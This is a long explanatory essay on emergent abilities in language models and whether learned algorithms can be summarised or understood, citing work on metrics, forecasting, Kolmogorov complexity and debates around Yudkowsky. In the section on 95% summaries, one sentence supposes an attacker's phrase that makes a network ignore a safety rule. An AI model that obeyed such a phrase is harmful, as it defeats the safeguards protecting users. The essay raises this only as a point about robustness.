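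The same reasoning applies to real scores for three-digit addition, which Krakauer and colleagues quote as 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The exact-match score rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and 19 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

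These figures are rough because some three-digit sums have four-digit answers, a token may contain several digits, and an error in one digit can cause another. The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters is also large, and three points can't show how sudden a change was within it.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, for a fixed set of outputs from a given family of models, apparent emergence comes from the researcher's choice of metric. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The researchers rescored outputs with measures that give partial credit, and Quanta Magazine reports that in addition problems, the sequence of digits the models predicted became increasingly correct as the number of parameters grew.

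Where this is right, the jump is a case of engineer oversight, because simple arithmetic could have shown a competent person beforehand that the scoring rule would make gradual progress look sudden. Wei and colleagues did notice the problem, and warned in their own paper that scoring by exact match may make a series of small improvements look like emergence.

The argument about metrics explains only why the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A model that gets 80% of three-digit sums right, however gradually it improved, may have learned a general method of addition, or it may have seen many of the sums in its training data. A smoother graph is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether the model uses higher-level logic or a shortcut.

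### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Partial credit can mislead too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that gets only the first digit wrong might answer 2724, which earns three-quarters of the marks on a digit-by-digit score but is off by 7,000. For someone who needs the sum, exact match may be the better measure, and the jump in the exact-match score marks the point at which the model becomes useful.

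Wei and colleagues thought that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jump on some classification tasks, where the model picks one option and doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. On six tasks, they did find that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would begin to rise.

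A multiple-choice score can still hide progress, because each answer is marked either right or wrong. A model that raises its probability for the correct option from 25% to 35% gets no credit if it gives another option 40%. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at the probabilities. They used MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, to test copies of models saved at different stages of training.

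Two of their measures were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and adds up the results. With four options, an even guess scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect answer scores 0. If the jump in accuracy had been only an effect of right-or-wrong marking, both measures should have improved steadily beforehand. Instead, both measures and accuracy began to improve at the same point, when the loss in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell below a certain threshold.

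This is good evidence that right-or-wrong marking doesn't cause every jump, but it doesn't show what changed in the model. One mundane possibility is that a model has to learn to answer with the letter of an option before any knowledge it has can affect the three measures. The threshold would then mark the point where the model learns the exam's format, and the engineers would again have overlooked something about the test.

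*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained on addition with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. When the researchers tested the networks on sums of a different length from those in training, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others badly.

To check that exact match hadn't created the clusters, they scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. If the losses on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the answer scores 3. This measure changes smoothly as the model improves, and the two clusters remained, so right-or-wrong thresholds can't have produced them. The measure is still strict, since one bad token determines the score.

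Such clusters suggest another explanation for sudden abilities, which is that larger models are more likely to land in the good cluster. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing the smaller fail and the larger succeed, which it would probably report as emergence. In the other 46% of cases, both fail, both succeed, or only the smaller succeeds. Developers rarely train the same large model many times because doing so is expensive, so they would find it hard to notice that chance was involved.

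Abrupt changes also occur in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped at the same time while a small model was training. The definition of emergence based on model size doesn't cover this change because, as with the grokking networks, it happened during training.

### Predicting abilities in advance

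A language model's overall loss falls smoothly with scale over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei and colleagues note. But that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can barely change it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for the right digit rises from 10% to 90%, the usual measure of loss falls by about 2.2 on those tokens, but the overall average falls by only about 0.00002.

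One common way to predict larger models' test scores is to transform the scores mathematically so that they follow a straight line when plotted against loss, then extend the line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found a close fit to such lines in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely. An engineer who relied on straight lines would be wrong more often than right and might not know in which cases, though a different method may still predict the other 61%.

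*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast instead of choosing a curve. The network receives the model's accuracy so far in training and its loss on individual tokens. The individual losses contain information that their average omits. A model with losses of 1 and 1 on two tokens has the same average loss as a model with losses of 0 and 2, but the second model will do better on a test that depends only on the first token.

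Across 66 tasks, this method predicted accuracy 44% better on average than the logistic, or S-shaped, curves that researchers often use. The improvement is substantial, but it is relative to another method, so an engineer can't use it to work out how far off a particular forecast will be. The forecast also comes from a learned algorithm, so she may know what score to expect without having any idea why.

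Forecasting is harder when small models score zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods from 2024 for handling this. Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 10,000 will both usually score zero on an ordinary test. With enough attempts, researchers can measure the tenfold difference and track progress. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller model size. They used the size of this shift to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without the extra training.

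*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026) makes the bolder claim that researchers can forecast emergence for each training run with calibrated intervals, so a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. If this works for the largest models, many abilities that meet Wei and colleagues' definition will become predictable. They would still be emergent in McKenzie's sense, because he doesn't require unpredictability.

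Even a very good forecasting method can predict scores only on tests that somebody has thought of. Wei and colleagues point out that pre-training doesn't explicitly include the tasks people later give a model, and that probably nobody knows every task it can do. A forecast score also doesn't show how the model gets its answers. An engineer who correctly predicts that a model will score 90% on three-digit addition still has to look inside it to find out whether it rotates numbers round a circle or looks up their last digits in a table.

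## Can an algorithm be too complex to summarise?

An engineer who looks inside a network may find nothing she can explain to a colleague. She may have looked in the wrong way, but some people argue that a learned algorithm can be too complex to summarise. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a summary. A summary should be shorter than the algorithm and let a person predict the algorithm's output to a stated accuracy on stated inputs.

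Many descriptions meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose the network that adds numbers from 0 to 99 has learned to get all 10,000 sums right.

| Description of the adding network | Shorter than the weights? | Accurate? | Usable by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of its 51,072 weights | No | On every input | No |
| The training code, training pairs and random seed | Yes | On every input | No |
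| "It always answers 99" | Yes | On 1% of inputs | Yes |
| "It adds the two numbers" | Yes | On every input | Yes |

The last description predicts the totals, but not the effect of damaging a particular unit. Predicting that requires a longer summary.

Someone who says a network can't be summarised may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that no description shorter than the network is exact, that the short exact descriptions are no use to a person, or that the descriptions a person could use are too inaccurate.

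Length alone can make a description unusable. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a person reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits (binary digits) a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, would take seven years to read, because it takes up 28 billion bits even after its parameters are heavily rounded. At the same speed, a person could read the adding network's weights in under four hours without learning how it adds.

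### Most strings have no shorter description

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and so measures how short an exact description can be. A very short program can print a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the full list. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can include a fixed-length translator for another.

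A simple count shows why the coin tosses are so hard to shorten. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than c bits, someone needs a program of at most n − c − 1 bits, and the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

Each program outputs at most one string, so these programs can produce fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ strings, or less than one in 2ᶜ. For c = 10, that is less than one in 1,024. For example, there are only 1,023 short programs for the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits.

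Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same measure to everything a model does. He proves that if an explanation's shortest program is significantly shorter than the model's, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. His two-line proof is that if the explanation never differed, its program would also be a program for the model, and the model would be simpler than assumed. The theorem is correct but weak, since a single wrong prediction among billions satisfies it. It also doesn't show that the shortest program for any particular network is long.

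Nor does the counting proof, which concerns strings picked at random. Training doesn't pick weights at random.

### A short description that explains nothing

The adding network's weights take up about 1.6 million bits when stored at 32 bits each. Instead of the weights, the engineer could send a colleague the training code, which might be 2,000 characters long (16,000 bits), along with the 3,000 training pairs at 14 bits each and a 32-bit random seed. This message would be less than 4% as long, and the colleague could rerun the training on identical software and hardware to get exactly the same weights.

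A language model's training text is usually much longer than its weights, so describing the weights by how they were trained is no shorter than listing them. But a chess network that learns only by playing against itself needs no examples. Its training code and seed describe its weights completely, however many there are, though they don't explain how it chooses a move.

Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth. The organisms compete, and after a fixed number of generations the program prints the winner. The winner may have an intricate body and a capable brain, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program, which only has to specify the artificial biology and the rules of the competition. A few million random changes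 to the biology would raise the complexity enormously without improving anything.

Yudkowsky pointed out that taking in random bits increases a system's Kolmogorov complexity without helping it solve mathematical problems. He was replying to people who thought a closed system could not become more intelligent because it cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity. High Kolmogorov complexity is therefore no sign of ability, and a system can be hard to understand even if its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

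Unlike a random string, Yudkowsky's winner has a long history. Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, measures this by logical depth, roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest one. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the only known short program for them has to calculate pi, but nobody has proved that they are.

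According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), Bennett first considered timing the shortest program. But a program a few bits longer might run far faster, so his definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) covers other programs too. It counts an object as deep if every program that produces it quickly is longer than it needs to be by some stated number of bits. He imagines replacing all the accidents in Earth's history with the random-looking output of a short program. The plants and animals in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as ours.

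*Measuring complexity* (2019) illustrates the trade-off between a program's length and its running time with a program that prints the structure of electrons and nuclei in an object. One version contains the whole structure and prints it at once, while a much shorter version calculates it slowly from quantum mechanics. A network's weights are like the long, fast program, and its training code is like the short, slow one. An engineer wants a program that is both short and fast, and one exists for some networks. For example, the modular-addition network trained for thousands of passes, but anyone who knows the rotation formula can calculate its answers directly.

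A long training run therefore does not prove depth. Bennett similarly remarks that an old rock is not deep if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

### Do some tasks require a complex algorithm?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that one very broad task requires a complex algorithm. His predictors read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Even with unlimited time, memory and data, a predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

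The proof constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor always gets wrong. At each step, the predictor sees the digits so far and guesses the next one, and the next digit is the opposite of its guess. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, because the predictor can't learn it. The predictor's complexity therefore can't be much below n.

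An algorithm's complexity here is the number of bits needed to specify it, so a complex algorithm can still be easy to explain. Legg describes a predictor of this power in a paragraph. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output has matched the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and stop producing digits, so the predictor must be given the number of programs that will keep going for ever. That number takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. No general method can calculate it, but a reader can understand how the predictor works without knowing it.

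The theorem also depends on sequences that are almost impossible to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once n is large enough. This covers any sequence that a practical computer could go on generating. The simple predictor is unusable in practice, because after seeing 100 digits it would run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for up to that many steps each. A network that has to answer within seconds may well need to be more complex, but this can't be concluded from Legg's theorem, which doesn't account for the time a predictor takes.

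### Langton's ant

A short set of rules can also fail as a summary when the process it describes is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find the outcome than to run the process. A standard example of apparently irreducible behaviour is an imaginary ant that the computer scientist Christopher Langton described in 1986. It walks on an endless grid of squares, all white at first. On a white square it turns right and on a black square it turns left. Either way, it switches the colour of the square and moves forward one square.

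At first the ant draws small patterns, some symmetrical. Its path is then disorderly until about step 10,000, after which the ant repeats a cycle of 104 steps for ever. Each cycle moves it two squares along a diagonal, so it builds a straight road leading away from the disorder. People discovered the road by running the ant, because it isn't apparent from the rules.

No one knows a way to find the ant's position at step 7,000 without going through the earlier steps. Its position at step 1,000,000 is easier to find, because by then the ant has completed about 9,500 cycles on its road and is roughly 19,000 squares across and 19,000 squares up or down from where the road began. "Disorder for 10,000 steps, then a diagonal road" is a good partial summary of a run that is unpredictable in detail.

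Mathematicians have proved that the ant never stays within a limited area, whatever pattern of squares it starts on. It has also built a road from every finite starting pattern anyone has reported, but no one has proved that it always will.

A single pass through a network is a poor example of irreducibility, because it takes a fixed number of steps and an engineer can run it. A language model writing an essay is more like the ant, since each word depends on those before it, and there may be no way to know the 700th without generating the first 699. A user can still predict that the essay will be in English and will defend the position she asked for.

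### What no method can decide

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. The same is true of any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

To see why, suppose a method could always tell whether a program adds correctly. Given any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P, ignores the result and then adds its two inputs. The second program adds correctly only if P finishes, so the method would reveal whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

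Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a method that works on many programs and gives no answer for the rest, or a proof that one particular program adds. It also doesn't apply to a single pass through a network, which always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. An engineer can check the adding network by trying all 10,000 pairs. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. The theorem becomes relevant if a model can write and run programs with no limit on time or memory.

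### Why nobody can prove that a network has no summary

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a limit that bears more directly on summaries. For any consistent system of axioms strong enough to express statements about programs, there is a fixed length such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular object's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds it.

Suppose mathematicians could prove that the shortest program for printing a particular string has more than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes this about any string, and prints that string. This search program needs only the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number 1,000,000, so it might be 10,000 bits long. A 10,000-bit program would then print a string that supposedly requires more than a million bits. So if the axioms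 are consistent, no such proof can exist.

The counting argument shows that more than 99.9% of strings of two million bits can't be shortened by more than 10 bits, but this result means that nobody can prove it of any particular string. Legg proves a similar theorem about his predictors. For large enough n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates that this limit is on the order of n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

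A large network takes up far more bits than that. Its engineers can't prove, in this sense, that it has no exact description of, say, a million bits, though finding one would refute the claim. They can still prove narrower claims. For example, they could test every decision tree with three questions from a fixed list and show that none matches the network.

A failed attempt to summarise an algorithm is also evidence that no usable summary exists. Suppose a research method would find a usable summary 70% of the time if there were one, and a team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the method fails, that probability drops to 23%.

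Further failures to find a simple description of a network are weaker evidence that none exists if every team describes the network in the same terms. A team that had searched Othello-GPT only for whether each disc was black or white, and not for whether it belonged to the player about to move, might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule out explanation?

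In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that language models cannot explain themselves because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. Cheng adds that a larger system could explain the model but would itself need explaining, and that people cannot explain the model either because they don't fully understand their own brains.

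Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, shows that for any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in that system. The theorem doesn't prevent a system from describing itself. Gödel's own argument encodes statements about arithmetic's formulas and proofs within arithmetic, and many short programs print their own complete code.

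A language model is also a program that computes outputs, not a system of axioms. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) explains that, by another result that goes back to Gödel, whatever a machine computes has a derivation in a formal system of arithmetic. This supports the opposite conclusion, because for any given prompt and random seed, there is a proof that the model produces the output it does. The proof may be billions of lines long and useless to a person, but its length has nothing to do with incompleteness.

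Cheng's other two steps would rule out explanations that researchers already have. For example, Nanda and colleagues explained the modular-addition network without first explaining their own brains or computers. Other writers use Gödel's theorem more cautiously. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares its results with Gödel's only as a historical analogy and states that they are not corollaries of his.

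Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction based on expert systems, programs that AI researchers built in the 1980s by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. He argues that if human-readable rules could completely describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system. Expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so he concludes that no such rules can exist. But the history shows only that the rules people wrote by hand were weaker. Other readable rules might still match a language model, including rules that researchers might one day recover from a trained network.

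### When is 95% enough?

Suzuki and Wang have a better argument against complete explanations. They prove that if the right outputs in an environment are complex and an AI system performs well there, no explanation of the system can be both short and completely accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 1/8. Anyone with a complete explanation of how the model responds to that question could calculate its probabilities for every answer, and would then need only about three more bits to pick out the right one. The explanation and those three bits together form a program that produces the answer, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

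The proof is sound, but it sets a low minimum length for most explanations, because the shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer itself. The minimum is almost zero for a yes-or-no question and at most about a page for a one-page answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that a full explanation of a network must be nearly as long as the weights, though the complexity of the world may require long explanations for other reasons. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, which is sensible even without the theorem.

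How much shorter an incomplete explanation is than an exact one depends on how regular the system is. Suppose the adding network gets 9,500 of its 10,000 sums right and gives wrong answers with no pattern to the other 500. The two-word summary "It adds" then predicts 95% of its outputs, but an exact description would also have to list the exceptions. Identifying each pair of numbers takes 14 bits and recording the wrong answer takes 8, so the list takes 11,000 bits, about 200 times the length of the summary.

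Allowing some errors would save much less if the network followed no rule. If coin tosses decided a million yes-or-no answers, a description that gets only 95% of them right would still typically need about 71% as many bits as the complete list.

Sometimes the exceptions follow a rule of their own. If the 500 wrong answers are exactly the sums whose first number is 95 or more, the engineer can add that condition to her summary. She still can't predict what the wrong answers will be, but she knows which sums the system will get wrong.

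Whether the missing 5% matters depends partly on how often those inputs come up. Rao distinguishes average error, which takes this frequency into account, from worst-case error, which doesn't. If the summary fails whenever the first number is 95 or more, and only then, it will always work for someone who starts with lower numbers and always fail for someone who starts with 97. If the exceptions are scattered, a bookkeeper who does 100 random sums should expect to meet about five and has a 0.6% chance of meeting none.

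The rare cases may also be the reason for having the system. In the pneumonia study, 1.2% of the NIH chest X-rays showed the disease. If a network flags 1.2% of them, the summary "it never flags anything" correctly predicts its answer 98.8% of the time, but no doctor could use that summary.

Average error is even less informative when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. A summary might be wrong on only one input in a billion, but if that input is a phrase that makes the network ignore a safety rule, an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

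An engineer who relies on a 95% summary therefore needs a way to recognise the inputs it doesn't cover. If the adding network fails only when the first number is 95 or more, she can send those sums to a calculator. If the 500 failures are scattered with no pattern, she would have to check every sum with the calculator, so the network would save her no work.

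## Could engineers have built an equally capable system that they understood?

Engineers have already built such a system for addition. A pocket calculator gets every sum right, and its designers can explain each step. The network with two weights, once both have settled at 1, also adds as well as the one with 51,072. Nobody has built a system they understand that can translate a sentence or answer a question in English as well as a learned system can. This may be because too few people have tried, or because any system that can do these things has to contain more than a person can follow.

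### Artificial arithmetic

Yudkowsky has long argued that people should have looked harder for a system they could understand. His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their calculators are giant tables of sums that experts type in by hand. The tables only cover numbers up to one hundred, so 200 + 200 returns an error. People propose ways to improve the calculators, but nobody tries to find out what addition is. Some suggest storing more sums, evolving an adding machine, or waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain. Others want a machine that learns arithmetic from the Web, or a neural network that does sums without its creators ever understanding how.

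In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) he describes a man who admired neural networks because "we don't have any idea how they do it". Together the two essays make an argument in five steps:

1. Not knowing how a network works is a fact about the observer, not about the network.
2. The observer's ignorance therefore can't be what makes the network work.
3. People who don't understand a problem can't see what stands in the way of solving it, so plans for getting round their ignorance look promising and then fail.
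4. Builders therefore need the missing insight before they can build the system.
5. If they somehow succeeded without it, they would have no reason to expect a good outcome.

Engineers' ignorance of how a network works doesn't make it more capable. The modular-addition network worked no better before Nanda and colleagues discovered its method than after. But the man in the essay could have argued, more carefully, that whatever makes a network capable also makes it hard to understand. Ignorance would then be a side effect of the capability, and engineers might be unable to remove the ignorance without losing the capability too. Yudkowsky's point about observers doesn't answer this argument.

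His best example of a necessary insight comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if there was also a small earthquake, there probably wasn't. Researchers once wrote dozens of special logics to handle such exceptions. Pearl's graphical models, which give each event a probability that depends on its causes, handle them all with one rule.

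Suppose burglars come on 2 nights in 1,000 and earthquakes on 1 in 1,000, independently, and that either always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglar is 0.002/0.002998, or about 67%. If we then learn there was an earthquake, the chance drops back to 0.2% because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm, and nobody has to write an exception for earthquakes to get this result.

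### Success without the insight

Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion from such cases: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has refuted this. Engineers trained large networks on text from the Web without knowing how to write a program that understands English, and the networks learned to write prose and repair software. They also learned some arithmetic, so two of the proposals that the parable makes fun of have literally worked. (They worked badly at first, as the early scores on three-digit sums showed.)

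Yudkowsky said in 2008 that people could eventually build an AI they didn't understand by copying a brain part by part or by simulating evolution on an enormous computer. He didn't say the same of running the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, which is the item on his list closest to what happened. The engineers did have some insight. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer didn't scale well, so researchers had to find better designs. But they mostly learned how to make networks learn, and still couldn't explain how a network translates a sentence.

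Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that people can't trust a system they built without understanding it. One reader of *Artificial Addition* compared advanced AI to William Tell's target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. Another replied that Tell had practised on less dangerous targets first. Practice helps engineers if the mistakes of today's systems are survivable and resemble those of later ones, but nobody knows how far that is true. A system that gets good results can also have a serious hidden weakness, as the pneumonia network did. These are reasons to want understanding, but relying on them means giving up the claim that nobody can build a capable system without it.

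### The colour of tyres

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that waiting for more insight might not have produced a readable system anyway. In the discussion of Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, he asked whether Yudkowsky's preferred system would have facts such as "tires are usually black" written into its source code.

If the code includes facts about tyres, engineers must also write in everything else the system needs to know, and the world is so complicated that the code becomes too large and complex to grasp. If it doesn't, the code must describe a learning algorithm that learns about tyres itself. That code might be short and clear, but so was the code for GPT-3, a system Yudkowsky has always considered inscrutable. Byrnes could not work out what third possibility Yudkowsky had in mind.

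The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second, because a system can be too large to read and still be easy to inspect. Suppose the code contained ten million facts of ten words each. At 238 words a minute, reading them all without a break would take about 290 days. But an engineer could look up "tyre" in a few seconds, read the facts stored there and correct any errors, which she can't do with a list of weights.

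### Vast contents, readable rules

Yudkowsky's defenders say he expected people to understand the form in which a system stores beliefs and its rules for revising them and choosing actions, even if it held a billion beliefs. They say he never expected people to understand every fact in the system.

A very simple version would keep two counts for each kind of thing and estimate the chance that a tyre is black as (black tyres seen + 1)/(tyres seen + 2). After 98 tyres, 96 of them black, the estimate is 97/100. The rule fits on one line, and anyone can check which counts produced a particular estimate.

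The counts are readable only because someone has already sorted the world into tyres and other things. A camera supplies a grid of brightness values. A program has to weigh thousands of small clues against one another to recognise a tyre in that grid, and trained networks do this far better than handwritten rules. A readable system of beliefs may therefore need an unreadable part to connect it to the world.

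Some defenders accept an unreadable model of the world and ask only for readable goals. A system that knew far more than people do would have beliefs they couldn't follow in any case, but its goal might be short enough to check. A readable goal would be valuable, though it would still depend on the unreadable model. A system instructed to protect people, for example, would protect whatever it classified as a person.

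Current language models don't have this structure. One network contains both what the model knows about the world and how it reaches decisions, and it learns concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" in the same way as it learns about tyres. The most successful design is therefore not divided up as Yudkowsky's defenders hoped, but a design divided that way may still be possible.

Kaarel, another writer on AI safety, objects to the idea of a fixed structure that fills up with content. *An advent of thought* (2025) compares the study of thinking to mathematics, where Kaarel expects the important theorems not yet proved to always outweigh those already proved. Kaarel thinks no single account would complete the theory of thinking, just as no single theorem would complete mathematics. A mind that goes on improving keeps reinventing its methods at nearly every level, so a description of its rules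 would soon be out of date. A child who learns algebra, for instance, gains facts but also a new way to attack problems that previously had nothing to do with algebra.

One reader replied that a "very finite legible learning algorithm" could find all the facts and all the methods, and that human genes build one into the brain. Such an algorithm has settings, such as how many times a pattern must recur before the learner expects it again. There may be no ideal values, but many work well enough. The engineers who made AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, never found the ideal settings, and it still played far better than any person. Better settings that cut its practice from 40 million games to 20 million would have saved about 12 hours.

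Kaarel answered that adults have much more to do mathematics with than evolution gave them at birth. If they acquired it by reprogramming themselves, their mathematical ability no longer comes from a fixed algorithm they were born with. Another reader pointed out that nobody has written down the brain's learning algorithm, so we can only guess whether people could understand it.

Even if the guess is right, it doesn't help the engineer much, because the second half of Byrnes's dilemma describes just such a case: a short algorithm builds a mind, which then devises its own methods. Kaarel is less certain about the practical question, and leaves open whether people could make an understandable AI that proves impressive theorems with a realistic amount of computing.

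### Is deep learning the source of the difficulty?

Yudkowsky and others often complain of "giant inscrutable matrices", the large grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that the difficulty of understanding these networks has little or nothing to do with matrices. On this view, any other kind of model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be just as hard to understand, because it would also have to represent everything people write about.

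1a3orn adds that matrices are easier to study than the brain, the other kind of system known to produce general intelligence. Engineers can copy a network and read any of its weights exactly. Neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of their connections could take a huge effort.

The essay also argues against Yudkowsky from his own premise. If inscrutability is a fact about the observer, it isn't a property of the matrices. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, but Johannes Kepler used them to discover the laws of planetary motion.

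The networks in earlier sections partly support 1a3orn's view. A network that learned only modular addition could be understood, while networks that learn from all kinds of text mostly can't be. But the subject isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to understand. The rules of Othello fit on a page, so Othello-GPT's many local rules probably come more from the network's design than from the game, and a different design might have fewer of them.

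1a3orn also thinks that general intelligence probably requires very many simple connected units, because neither evolution nor programmers have found another way. The programmers' failure is better evidence than evolution's, because all the intelligent animals started with neurons, so evolution had little chance to try anything else.

Wyeth, whose essay Byrnes was discussing, thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it wouldn't remain a "glass box", a system whose builders can see how it works, because it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One reason is Legg's theorem on the complexity of predictors. Another is that perfectly compressed data looks random, so if learning means compressing knowledge, a learner's memory should look more and more like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

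Wyeth also cites computer scientist Manuel Blum's speedup theorem. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves one, another is much faster on all but a few inputs. In the standard examples, the faster program stores more of the results that the slower one has to work out. A system that keeps getting faster this way accumulates stored facts that follow no evident rule.

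Wyeth describes all this as intuitive speculation, and the mathematics is suggestive at best. Blum's problems are artificial, and a practical learner doesn't have to come close to perfect compression. Language models don't seem close to it, since they usually keep working after engineers round their weights heavily. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to yield somewhat more elegant and much safer algorithms, though not because their initial code would be short.

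### When the rules are known and the behaviour isn't

In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), a set of mailing list posts, Richard Loosemore argues that even an AI with readable rules could behave in ways its designers did not foresee. He bases this on complex systems, which consist of many simple parts that interact and adapt. Most such systems become chaotic or settle into a fixed state, but some show large-scale order that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. His example is the Game of Life, whose rules take a few lines. He doubts that anyone will ever find equations that turn those rules into a list of all the regular patterns that can arise.

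Yudkowsky and others wanted to build an AI from parts that revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, hoping that the whole system would reason the same way. Loosemore objected that complex systems rarely behave like their parts, so an AI built this way might work well with a few carefully prepared facts but gradually stop working as it learned more for itself. He added that, if so, nobody could absolutely guarantee that it would be friendly.

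Loosemore's evidence comes from systems whose parts interact freely, but engineers can avoid many surprises by restricting how the parts interact. Chip designers can work out what a chip with billions of transistors will do because they allow only a few kinds of connection. He anticipated this reply. He granted that the core of a Bayesian system might be perfectly predictable, but expected trouble from the parts that learn new concepts from the world.

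This part of his argument has held up fairly well, because the learned concepts are where engineers have lost track of what their systems do. He did not prove that this must happen. He admitted that a full Bayesian system might not be complex in his sense, and nobody has built one that could settle the question.

### The bitter lesson

Loosemore was criticising a system that didn't exist, but engineers have often tried to build what they understood about a task into a working program. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that this helps at first but later holds progress back. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge.

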